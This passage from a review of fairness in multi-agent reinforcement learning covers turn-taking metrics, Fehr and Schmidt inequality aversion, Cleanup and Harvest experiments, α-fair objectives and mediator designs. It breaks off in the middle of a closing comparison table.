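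An alternation measure would be a better target, but agents could exploit it too. In the follow-up's three-agent example, A wins two rounds alone, B and C tie in the third, and the pattern repeats. This pattern scores 0.47 on the main alternation measure, compared with 0.36 for random play, because all three agents reach the jar in every window. Yet A collects 75% of the reward. The ratio of lowest to highest payoff, 0.17, shows the unfairness more clearly in this case.

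The follow-up also introduces a faster measure, Rotational Periodicity, which could mislead even more easily if used as a target. It averages two scores for each agent. One compares the agent's number of lone wins with an equal share, and the other compares its average wait between wins with the ideal wait of n − 1 rounds for n agents. Across 30 combinations of group size, memory, payment rule and type of player, its rank correlation with the main alternation measure was 0.97. With ten agents, it took about a twentieth of the time to compute.

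But an agent's average wait depends almost entirely on how often it wins, rather than when. In AAABBB, A waits 0 rounds between its first and second wins, 0 between its second and third, and 3 from its third win until the end. Its average wait is 1, which is the ideal, and so is B's. AAABBB therefore gets the same perfect score as ABABAB. The faster measure probably tracks the slower one so well in these experiments because the learners' main problem was too few lone wins, which both measures detect.

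Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that designers could use Rotational Periodicity to reward agents for taking turns, though they haven't tested this. By the calculation above, two agents could earn nearly the full reward if one won every round in the first half of training and the other won every round in the second. The follow-up warns that a measure used in training is no longer an independent test of the result, and recommends evaluating the agents with a different measure or inspecting the sequence of wins directly.

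### When the order of wins matters

If agents are patient and can save what they win, only the totals may matter. With γ at 0.999 per round, the agent that goes first gets 50.03% of the discounted wins under strict alternation and 50.08% if the pattern AAABBB repeats forever, so an agent that maximises its own discounted reward has almost no reason to prefer either pattern. Order matters much more when waiting is bad in itself, as it is for a car at a junction or a device that needs a radio channel to send an urgent message.

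Strict alternation isn't always the fairest order. In the pattern ABBA, each agent wins once in each pair of rounds, and the agents take turns going first. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent that wins the first round gets 52.6% of the discounted wins under ABAB but only 50.3% under ABBA. Yet two repetitions of ABBA score 0.68 on the main alternation measure, because the same agent sometimes wins twice in a row. ABAB is better for agents that need access at regular intervals, and ABBA is better for impatient agents that want equal shares of the discounted reward.

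## Writing inequality aversion into an agent's reward

The scores in the previous section measure a whole group's outcome after the fact. A designer can also give each agent a reward that falls when its payoff differs from the others'. The agent still maximises only its own reward, but that reward now depends on the others' payoffs. This can make cooperation an equilibrium, and it has helped simulated agents manage shared resources. It can also give an agent a reason to lower others' payoffs even when its own does not rise.

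### Fehr and Schmidt's utility function

The usual formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 in *A theory of fairness, competition, and cooperation*. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players j. The term rᵢ is the player's own payoff. The sum multiplied by α adds up how far other players are ahead of player i, so α measures the dislike of being behind. The sum multiplied by β adds up how far player i is ahead of others, so β measures the dislike of being ahead. Dividing by N − 1 turns each sum into an average over the other players.

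For example, suppose three players get 10, 6 and 2, and the player with 6 has α = 1 and β = 0.5. That player loses 4/2 = 2 for being behind one player and 0.5 × 4/2 = 1 for being ahead of the other, so its utility is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The formula doesn't include payoffs to anyone who isn't a player, such as the customers of two sellers that keep their prices high.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives both players a utility of 3, because their payoffs are equal. A lone defector gets 5 but is ahead by 5, so its utility is 5 − 5β. Against a cooperator, cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, or β ≥ 0.4. In general, the cutoff is (T − R)/(T − S), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and S the lone cooperator's payoff.

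Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large β is. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets a utility of −5α, instead of the 1 they would get by defecting, so the dislike of being behind makes cooperation riskier. Suppose β is 0.6. If α is 0, cooperating is the better choice when the other player cooperates more than half the time. If α is 1, the other player has to cooperate more than 6/7 of the time. Two gradient learners that start by cooperating half the time would then both drift into defection, even though mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

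In a repeated game, the dislike of being behind can rule out unequal arrangements. In the earlier example, player 1 defects every second round and player 2's payoff alternates between 3 and 0. Player 2's utility alternates between 3 and −5α, which averages less than 1 once α exceeds 0.2. Player 2 would then rather defect forever, no matter how patient it is. The same aversion can also rule out a fair arrangement. If the players take turns being the lone defector, each averages 2.5, but one of them is behind by 5 in every round. With β at 0, both prefer constant defection once α exceeds 0.6.

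In the ultimatum game, a responder offered a share s below one half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and 0 from rejecting. It therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). This cutoff is a third when α is 1 and about 45% when α is 5, and it never exceeds one half. An inequality-averse responder turns down a low offer even from a proposer it will never meet again, whereas selfish Q-learners turned down low offers only because doing so could lead to better offers later.

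If the partner can't reject a split, its share depends entirely on the other agent's β, which measures how much that agent dislikes being ahead. An agent that keeps x out of 10 points has a utility of x − β(2x − 10), which rises by 1 − 2β for each extra point it keeps. It therefore splits the points equally if β is above 0.5, but if β is below 0.5 it keeps everything, as it would with no inequality aversion.

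### Selfish learners and a shared resource

Most experiments with inequality-averse learners use games more complicated than a single division. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied purely selfish agents in one such game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents move around a map and collect apples, which grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If agents pick an area clean, nothing grows there again until the game resets. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Each agent is an independent deep Q-learner rewarded only for the apples it collects.

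An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were too bad at collecting apples to deplete them. They then became good enough to strip the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they learned to fire at each other when competing for scarce apples. This kept some agents out of the game at any given time, which let the apples recover, and the total harvest rose to slightly above its original level.

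The selfish agents thus reached an efficient result through conflict rather than restraint. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It learned to guard a territory, harvested sustainably inside it, and collected more apples than the others. Perolat and colleagues also found more inequality on maps where agents could keep each other out of an area. Exclusion protects the resource by giving one agent a reason to look after it, but that agent gets most of the benefit.

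### Inequality-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added Fehr and Schmidt's terms to the rewards of deep reinforcement learners. Groups of five agents played two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest is similar to the apple game above. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if agents remove waste from a separate body of water. Cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from collecting apples, so each agent does better if it leaves the cleaning to others. In both games, an apple is worth 1 point, and an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

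The selfish agents, trained with a policy-gradient method, failed to reach good collective outcomes in either game.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs that arrive together, but agents in these games eat apples at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards. Each agent has a running total that follows the rule

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls how quickly old rewards fade. Suppose γλ is 0.95 and two agents eat one apple each, one step apart. The first agent is ahead by 1 for a single step, after which the totals are 0.95 and 1. Agents that take turns quickly therefore incur little penalty.

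Smoothing also makes the aversion much stronger than the value of β suggests. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A β of 0.05 would have no effect on an agent dividing points with a powerless partner. But if γλ is 0.95, a lead of one apple over everyone else fades so slowly that its penalties add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1 before discounting, which cancels the reward for the apple. With α = 5, the penalties for being one apple behind everyone else add up to 5 × 20 = 100.

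The two kinds of aversion helped in different games.

| Game | Dislike of being ahead | Dislike of being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large rise in total return, but most of the group must have it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents have it | Much larger improvement, even when only one agent in five has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes being ahead can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning, because this makes more apples grow for the others. In a group of five such agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that dislikes being behind can fine the agents that are ahead, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to them.

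In Harvest, agents help the group by taking fewer apples. An agent that dislikes being ahead gets a confusing signal about when to hold back, since its lead depends on where the apples happen to be. Fines work better because they reach an agent just as it is taking too much. One agent with a strong dislike of being behind could police the other four.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalty, it no longer helped in Cleanup, and agents in Harvest did not learn to police effectively. Selfish learners struggle to connect an apple eaten now with a shortage much later, and the penalty gives them immediate feedback. It may therefore help mainly with learning long-term consequences, a problem that would exist even if nobody cared about equality.

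The results provide much less evidence about equality itself. Hughes and colleagues tracked equality in Cleanup, using one minus the Gini index, but did not report how much it changed. For Harvest, they reported the total return, the number of apples eaten and how long the apples lasted, none of which shows how evenly the agents shared. Fines can also distort the equality measure. If two agents finish with scores of 10 and −8, the measure equals −3.5, although it should range from 0 to 1. An agent needs 50 apples to make up for one fine, so negative scores are plausible.

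In a later experiment, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) examined how the worst-off agent fares. They trained agents with several kinds of concern for others, including inequality aversion, in Cleanup and two other games. They found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, because somebody has to clean and the others can live off that agent's work. So a high total return is poor evidence of fairness, even when agents have an explicit fairness objective.

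### Closing a gap by destroying value

An agent can reduce inequality by raising a low payoff or by lowering a high one. Philosophers call the second "levelling down" when it helps no one else. Fehr and Schmidt's function often rewards it. In Harvest, for example, a fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, which narrows the gap by 49 if the sender is at least 49 points behind. If we count only these two agents, such a sender gains utility from the fine when α is greater than 1/49, or about 0.02. Hughes and colleagues used an α of 5.

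The fines in Harvest discouraged overharvesting, but Hughes and colleagues describe cooperation there as grossly inefficient, with fines consuming huge amounts of the collective reward. The agents ate many more apples than their total return would suggest.

The same study isolates the destructive motive in a small two-player game. One agent starts with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer can press a button that removes all the apples its partner hasn't yet collected, but it gains nothing by doing so. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but agents penalized for being behind did.

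Suppose the agents start with 20 and 10 apples, and the poorer one presses the button before its partner has eaten any. The payoffs become 0 and 10. This outcome is less efficient, with a total two-thirds lower, and less equal, with a Gini index of 0.5 instead of 0.17. But under the basic formula with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the utility of the agent that pressed the button rises from −40 to 9.5, because the formula penalizes being behind a hundred times as heavily as being ahead.

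Similar problems can arise in games without a button or a beam, such as Bach or Stravinsky. A player at the other's favourite concert gets 2 and is behind by 1, so its utility is 2 − α. If α is above 2, the player would rather go to its own favourite alone and get 0. It is then an equilibrium of the single round for each player to go to its own favourite, although it isn't one for selfish players.

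These are cases of Goodhart's law, because the agents reduce a penalty that stands for unfairness in ways the designer didn't intend. Relying on β rather than α partly fixes this. An agent that dislikes being ahead but doesn't mind being behind gains nothing by harming others, and as long as β is below 1, it won't throw away its own payoff to reduce its lead. In Cleanup, such agents solved the problem without losing much to fines.

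Another way to limit the damage is to keep a large weight on the agent's own payoff. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, tested this with fixed roles in the three-option ultimatum game from the earlier section. Each Q-learner has one table for its payoff and another for fairness. The fairness table records a bonus whenever the two players receive equal payoffs, including when both get nothing. The agent multiplies its fairness values by a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies its payoff values by one minus that weight, and picks the action with the highest sum.

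About 85% of choices were fair even with no weight on fairness. The table shows the results for a bonus of 0.2 and three different weights.

| Fairness weight | Proposer | Responder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly offers 0.5, sometimes 0.3 | Mostly demands 0.5 | Some unequal deals remain |
| 0.5 | Offers 0.5 | Accepts 0.3 more often than it demands 0.5 | Equal average payoffs |
| 0.8 | Offers 0.5 | Mostly demands 0.5 | Equal average payoffs |

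At the middle weight, the responder becomes "forgiving", meaning that it sets a low minimum for the offers it accepts. It still gets offers of 0.5, and the low minimum lets the deal go through when the proposer occasionally offers 0.3 while exploring. Selfish proposers learned to exploit responders who accepted low offers, but here the proposer's own fairness bonus prevents this. At a weight of 0.8, equality counts for enough in the responder's reward that it refuses even an accidental low offer.

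At a weight close to 1, the responder is indifferent between all three minimums, because accepting and refusing an offer of 0.5 both produce equal payoffs. It demands 0.8 about as often as either 0.3 or 0.5, so around a third of rounds end with both players getting nothing, and each averages about 0.33 instead of 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt's function would prevent this because it includes the player's own payoff, so an equal split gives a utility of 0.5 and a refusal gives 0.

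### Averse agents among selfish ones

An agent that dislikes being ahead may do badly among agents that don't. In Cleanup, nothing in its reward discourages the others from eating the apples that its cleaning produces. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are "quite exploitable", which is why cooperation required nearly the whole group to share the aversion. An agent with a strong dislike of being behind is harder to exploit, but it defends itself with fines that also reduce its own reward.

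The rules of the game also affect how easily others can exploit an inequality-averse agent. Zhang and colleagues paired a fairness-minded responder with a selfish proposer in the ultimatum game. When the fairness weight and bonus were low, the pair settled on the low offer. When the weight and bonus were high enough, the proposer learned to offer half, because the responder rejected anything less. The responder could punish an unfair offer by refusing it, whereas a cleaner in Cleanup can't withhold apples from agents that never clean.

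In this version, the proposer remembered only its own last offer, while in the main version both players remembered the offer and the minimum. With no fairness weight, this change alone eliminated the equal splits that selfish learners had previously reached. An agent's fairness objective may therefore have to compensate for its partner's limited memory.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) address the worry about exploitation more broadly. They designed a learning rule that combines fairness with efficiency and tested it against selfish learning in repeated two-player games. Each player's strategy sets its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. Occasionally, a player considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner switches if its own payoff would rise. A player using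 the combined rule applies one of two tests each time. Under the fairness test, it switches only if the gap between the players' payoffs would shrink, and under the efficiency test, only if their total payoff would rise. It uses the fairness test more often when the current gap is larger.

One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs, and mostly defected. When just one of them used the combined rule, nearly all pairs learned to cooperate.

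The two goals help at different stages. When both players always defect, their payoffs are equal, so the player using the combined rule tries to raise the total payoff and starts to cooperate some of the time. If the selfish learner takes advantage of this, the gap between their payoffs grows and the first player prioritises fairness. It moves towards strategies that cooperate only under certain conditions, until cooperation becomes the selfish learner's best response and it cooperates too.

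McAvoy and colleagues next let the learning rules compete in a population where rules that earned more spread. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to adjust their strategies. After about 60 chances, the combined rule did better whatever mixture of rules the population contained. It could spread from one player in a thousand, and once it was established, a few selfish learners could not invade.

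The combination of goals matters. Against a selfish learner, a player that tried only to raise the total payoff ended up cooperating while its partner defected. A player that tried only to reduce the payoff gap usually got an equal but low payoff, which it had no reason to improve. A player that mixed fairness with selfishness did about as well as a purely selfish one. This last result raises doubts about Fehr and Schmidt's function, which also combines an agent's own payoff with a dislike of gaps and gives no weight to the total. The evidence is indirect, though, because the player in this experiment switched between two tests instead of maximising a weighted sum.

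Selection didn't favour the combined rule in every game. In the hero game, a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, two selfish learners coordinated efficiently, but often the same player got the better payoff every time. If even one player used the combined rule, the pair took turns. Yet the rule couldn't displace selfish learning, because selfish pairs already had the highest possible average payoff, and selection in the model depends only on averages. The same was true of some versions of the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Selection therefore promoted fairness only where fairness also raised the average payoff.

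These learners could also compare the exact payoffs of two strategies against their current partner, which the Q-learners in other experiments could not do. An agent that learned from noisy rewards might not identify the strategies that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner.

There is some evidence that people behave similarly. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs, one generous and one that kept most of the gains for itself. Against either program, people would have earned the most money by cooperating every time. They cooperated about 31% of the time at the start, and by the end they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the greedy one. The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing against a computer.

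### Seeing other agents' rewards

An inequality-averse agent has to know whether its reward is higher or lower than the others'. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see everyone's smoothed reward at every step, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere. Car companies, for instance, have no reason to share their cars' objectives with each other. Even if agents reported their own rewards, one could understate its reward and gain concessions from the others, which is a form of the input spoofing described earlier.

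In Mohamed and colleagues' method, agents don't report their rewards to each other. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same model to other agents' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. The agent never sees the others' rewards, but it does have access to their observations and actions during training.

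In Cleanup, inequality-averse agents that used these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In a version of Harvest, by contrast, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most in total. But nearly all of the extra production went to one agent, so the group was no better off by the Nash welfare function.

The inequality-averse agents worked best when they also estimated what each agent was likely to earn later. If they considered only past rewards, an agent that had just cleaned the river would look poor to them, even though apples would soon grow for it.

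The usual comparison of agents' rewards starts afresh in every episode, so an agent can get the unpleasant job each time without its accumulated losses ever affecting the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated rewards over past episodes. In a game where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever that lets the others escape, the agents then shared the job instead of always leaving it to the same ones.

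Estimating rewards in this way works best when all agents value the same things. If one agent is rewarded for apples and another for a clean river, the first agent's model will estimate a low reward for the second even when the river is clean. Separately designed agents may well differ in this way.

### When equal pay is the wrong aim

Fehr and Schmidt's function penalizes every payoff gap. If agents differ in their abilities or in how much they earn for the same action, a gap may be unrelated to who cooperated. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction.

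| First prisoner / second prisoner | Years for the first | Years for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 | 6 |
| Only the first confesses | 0 | 8 |
| Only the second confesses | 3 | 5 |
| Both confess | 2 | 7 |

Staying silent is the cooperative choice. Whatever the first prisoner does, confessing shortens the second prisoner's sentence by a year and narrows the gap between their sentences by three, so a dislike of being behind only strengthens the second's reason to confess. For the first prisoner, staying silent adds a year to its sentence but narrows the gap by three, so it always stays silent if β is above 1/3. They serve 3 and 5 years. This is the smallest possible gap, but the second has exploited the first, and together they serve a year more than if both had stayed silent.

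Demir and colleagues found similar effects in a Harvest game with ten agents, five of which earned 1.5 per apple and five only 0.5. With ordinary inequality aversion, the low earners incurred such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected all the remaining apples. The researchers also tried social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' average moves away from a target. The low earners then fired at the high earners to reduce the difference.

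To fix this, they measure each agent's smoothed reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest value that agent has had so far, and compare the agents' positions on their scales. For the prisoners, each scale would run from that prisoner's worst sentence to their best. Both then score 2/3 when they stay silent, so there is no gap between them, and mutual silence becomes an equilibrium if β is at least 1. Rescaling also removes the units problem that affects sums of rewards, because multiplying one agent's rewards by ten doesn't change its position on the scale.

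Demir and colleagues also allow a stronger social term for agents whose actions affect the environment more, with weights the designer sets by hand. In their method, each agent compares itself only with agents it can see, and gets older information about the others from them. This reduces the need for global information, but agents still have to share their scores honestly.

With all three changes, both high and low earners in Harvest cooperated, and they fired at each other less. In the two-player game Coins, an agent gains by picking up any coin but harms the other agent by taking a coin of the other agent's colour. The agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour, whereas ordinary inequality aversion had produced only partial cooperation in this game.

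The rescaled comparison scores each agent against its own past, so an agent that has long been disadvantaged can appear satisfied. An agent that has never done better than two apples gets a perfect score when it reaches two again, while an agent used to twenty scores poorly with ten. Even when the scales work as intended, equal scores can leave the low earners in Harvest with a third of the high earners' reward for the same number of apples. A designer may want to leave that difference alone if it comes from something like an earlier conviction, but compensate for it if it comes from an arbitrary choice about how much to reward each agent. The agents' rewards alone aren't enough to tell which of these caused the difference.

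## Fairness goals and rules set for the whole group

Inequality aversion changes each agent's own reward. Someone who trains all the agents can instead give them a shared objective for the whole group. The operator of a marketplace or other shared environment can leave the agents self-interested and change the rules so that they get more reward by acting fairly.

### A shared reward and unequal roles

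The simplest common goal is a team reward, which every agent receives when the team succeeds. It removes the conflict between the agents but doesn't give them equal roles. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021) examines this in the pursuit game mentioned earlier. The team gets 50 points for catching the evader and loses 0.1 for each step without a capture. Pursuers that are faster than the evader can catch it alone, while slower ones have to work together.

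Under a team reward, most of the pursuers learned to herd the evader towards one teammate, and that teammate made the captures. All of them trained on the same reward, so the inequality was in how many captures each one made. This inequality would matter if, for example, each pursuer's owner were paid per capture.

Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if an agent's identity carries no information about its contribution to the team's reward, meaning that the mutual information between the two is zero. Their method, Fairness through Equivariance, builds the agents' neural networks so that swapping two pursuers' positions also swaps their actions. A pursuer's role can then depend on its position but not its identity. They prove that this makes the team fair if the pursuers are equally able and each is equally likely to start in any position. In the experiments, such teams spread their captures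 evenly, as Grupen shows for one pursuer speed.

The assumption about starting positions is important because a symmetric rule can still give one pursuer every capture if that pursuer always starts in the best place. A team that never catches anything also counts as fair under the definition.

A softer version of the method adds a penalty for asymmetric behaviour, and the designer chooses its weight. Pursuers trained this way made more catches than those trained with the strict version, and were fairer than those trained without constraints. Fast pursuers lost no performance by being fair, but the slower the pursuers were, the more performance they lost.

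Bach or Stravinsky suggests why making agents follow the same rule can lower their rewards when they depend on each other. If both players must follow the same rule and can't see past rounds, they do best by each choosing their own favourite half the time, which earns them only 1.25 each on average. If they can see who got their favourite last time, they can both follow the rule "give way if you got your favourite", which lets them take turns and earn 2.5 each on average.

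### The α-fair family

A common goal can also score how the agents divide their payoffs. The α-fair family comes from research on sharing bandwidth between network users. It converts each agent's payoff x into

x^(1 − a)/(1 − a)

and adds up the results. When a = 1, the logarithm of x takes the place of this formula. The exponent a, usually written α, sets how much the score favours worse-off agents. The table compares payoffs of 9 and 1 with payoffs of 4 and 4.

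| a | Score for 9 and 1 | Score for 4 and 4 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.77 | 4 and 4 |
| 2 | −1.11 | −0.50 | 4 and 4 |

The family includes all three welfare functions from the first section. At a = 0 the score is the sum of payoffs, at a = 1 it ranks outcomes as the product of payoffs does, and as a grows without limit it comes to depend only on the lowest payoff. A small gain for an agent with payoff x raises the score in proportion to x^(−a). When the payoffs are 9 and 1, a small gain for the poorer agent counts three times as much as the same gain for the richer agent at a = 0.5, nine times as much at a = 1, and 81 times as much at a = 2.

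Every α-fair score rises when one agent's payoff rises and the others stay the same. Destroying a richer agent's payoff therefore never raises the score, whereas it can raise Fehr and Schmidt's function. An α-fair score can still be higher for a more even split with a lower total, as it is for 4 and 4.

Only the score at a = 1 shares the product's immunity to a change in one agent's units.

Like the other fairness measures, these scores leave out everyone except the agents. If two sellers maximize an α-fair score of their profits, their customers could be worse off than if each seller pursued only its own profit, because selfish sellers might undercut each other.

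### α-fair agents in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) tested the logarithmic version. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return, plus w times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected returns. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 all agents have the same goal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when w is at least log(T/R)/log(R/S), where T, R and S are the payoffs for defecting alone, cooperating together and cooperating alone. The standard payoffs of 5, 3 and 0 can't be used directly because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a cutoff of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. Neither change would affect a selfish player, but a designer who uses logarithms has to choose the zero point carefully.

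Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in Cleanup, where apples grow only if an agent cleans the river. With the logarithmic goal and w = 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. A group trained to maximise the sum ate only about 40. Two of its agents ate nearly all the apples while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini index was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

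No group can have a higher total than agents that maximise the sum perfectly, so the second group must have failed to learn its goal. When the goal is the sum, an agent's reward depends heavily on what six others eat, which makes it hard to tell which of its own actions helped. The logarithmic goal divides each agent's part of the learning signal by that agent's expected return. Xu and colleagues argue that this reduces interference from other agents and encourages exploration when payoffs become unequal.

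Some self-interest also helped. Among the values of w tested, agents ate the most apples at w = 0.7. Agents that gave everyone equal weight (w = 1) did worst on both total apples and equality, although the Gini index stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples grew back fast enough for seven agents to put little pressure on the supply, so these experiments don't show how the method divides a scarce resource.

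In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same team (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) later had agents update one at a time in small steps, each taking account of the updates before its own. They prove that, in an idealised version of this method, the group's score never falls and the agents approach Nash equilibria. In these equilibria, no agent can raise the group's score by changing only its own behaviour, but a selfish agent might still be able to raise its own payoff.

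They compared exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with maximising the sum. In Harvest, the fair agents ate slightly more apples in total and had a lower Gini index. In Cleanup, they were again more equal but ate barely more apples in total, and a simpler algorithm from the earlier paper seemed to do better than the new ones. The threefold difference in the earlier experiment was therefore probably due in large part to the weak training of the agents that maximised the sum.

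Higher exponents generally led to more equal results but made training less stable. If one agent has an expected return of 100 and another has 1, an exponent of a = 1.5 gives the poorer agent's learning signal 1,000 times as much weight. If that agent is poor because it has learned badly, its noisy signal dominates the whole group's learning. At this exponent in Cleanup, one of the two new algorithms had sharp drops in the number of apples eaten.

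### The fair-efficient reward

An earlier method lets each agent pursue a separate goal. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave agent i the "fair-efficient" reward

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the group's average, and c is the most an agent can earn in one step. The numerator rewards a productive group, and the denominator penalises an agent for being either above or below the average. The constant ε, set at 0.1, prevents division by zero.

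In one test, four agents shared a resource that only one could occupy at a time. The last two columns of the table give the share of time that the least and most successful agents held it.

| Training goal | Resource in use | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| Inequality aversion | 72% | 4% | 35% |
| Group's average reward | 84% | 5% | 46% |
| Lowest agent's reward | 47% | 7% | 16% |
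| Fair-efficient reward | 90% | 18% | 28% |

Training agents directly to raise the lowest reward in the group was inefficient, because one agent's actions often have little effect on that reward, so the agent learns little from it. The comparison with inequality aversion is less informative because Jiang and Lu used α = 5 and β = 0.05, values that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for other games.

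The fair-efficient reward also needed more than one policy per agent to work well. When each agent learned a single policy, the resource was in use only 57% of the time. Jiang and Lu therefore gave each agent a controller that switches between four policies, one of which pursues the agent's own reward. The controller tended to choose that policy when the agent was below average and one of the other three when it was above.

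In a second game, agents grew larger and faster as they ate, so agents that ate more early on kept an advantage. Ten selfish agents ate 791 items in total, of which the most successful ate 202 and the least successful 1. With the fair-efficient reward, the total rose to 830 and every agent ate between 79 and 94 on average. Fairness improved efficiency here, probably because several fast agents cover more ground than one.

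Unlike the α-fair scores, this reward can favour levelling down. With c = 10, payoffs of 9 and 1 give each agent a reward of 0.56, while payoffs of 1 and 1 give each a reward of 1. Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies waste nothing and share equally, but their proof assumes that agents can divide unused resources in any proportion. If they can't, or haven't yet learned to, the richer agent may increase its reward by throwing its surplus away.

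### Reputation among selfish learners

A platform can also make fairness benefit agents whose own goals don't include it. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulated 50 Q-learners that could give up a reward of 1 to give another agent 10. After each encounter, a public rule labels the donor good or bad, and later partners can use that label to decide whether to help it. The table shows the label that each of four rules gives the donor.

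| Rule | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Image Score | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The population had a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5, and agents could treat the two groups differently. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. Stern Judging led to high cooperation and fairness. When the platform used Stern Judging within groups and Image Score between them, the agents sometimes learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation.

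Measuring only the amount of cooperation can miss this outcome. If every agent in this population helped only its own group, 82% of encounters would still end in help, but minority agents would earn one-eleventh as much as majority agents because they would rarely meet anyone willing to help them.

The learning rule makes cooperation easier to discover than it might be under other rules. When an agent receives help, it credits the benefit to its own last action in the same kind of situation. This builds in a link between giving and receiving help that an ordinary Q-learner would have to learn.

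### A mediator that chooses who leads

In some games the agent that moves first, the leader, has an advantage. In Bach or Stravinsky, once the leader commits to its favourite concert, the other player does best by following. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) adds a learning mediator that chooses the leader at each stage. The players stay selfish, while the mediator tries to maximise the lowest total payoff any player receives.

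One of their games is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower automatically copies the leader. If the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If it defects, it gets 3 and the follower gets −2. Over four rounds, a permanent leader that always defects ends with 12 and the follower with −8. Taking turns leading equalises the payoffs, but it doesn't make the leaders cooperate. Two agents that alternate end with 2 each if they always defect and 6 each if they always cooperate.

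The mediator encourages cooperation by keeping a record of past payoffs and letting agents that led fairly lead again. This incentive disappears in the last round because no one can lead again after it. The mediator therefore threatens to transfer some of a selfish leader's final payoff to the others. A leader gains only 1 by defecting in the last round, so a transfer slightly larger than 1 is enough to deter defection.

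With both incentives, the agents came close to the fairest possible result in this game and reached it in a version of Chicken, with either two or four players. Without the threat of a transfer, leaders could still defect at the end. When the agents voted for a leader, the results were erratic because selfish agents often failed to agree.

These results depend on followers whose responses are fixed rather than learned. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a selfish follower would defect after seeing the leader cooperate, and choosing the right leader wouldn't prevent that. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also prove that the agents can converge to the fairest outcome, but only for games in which leading is an advantage and every agent knows exactly how the game works.

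### Who has to take part

The methods differ in how much information and agreement they need. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works, not an experimental result.

| Method | Information needed | Agreement needed | Does it survive one developer opting out? |
|---|---|---|---|
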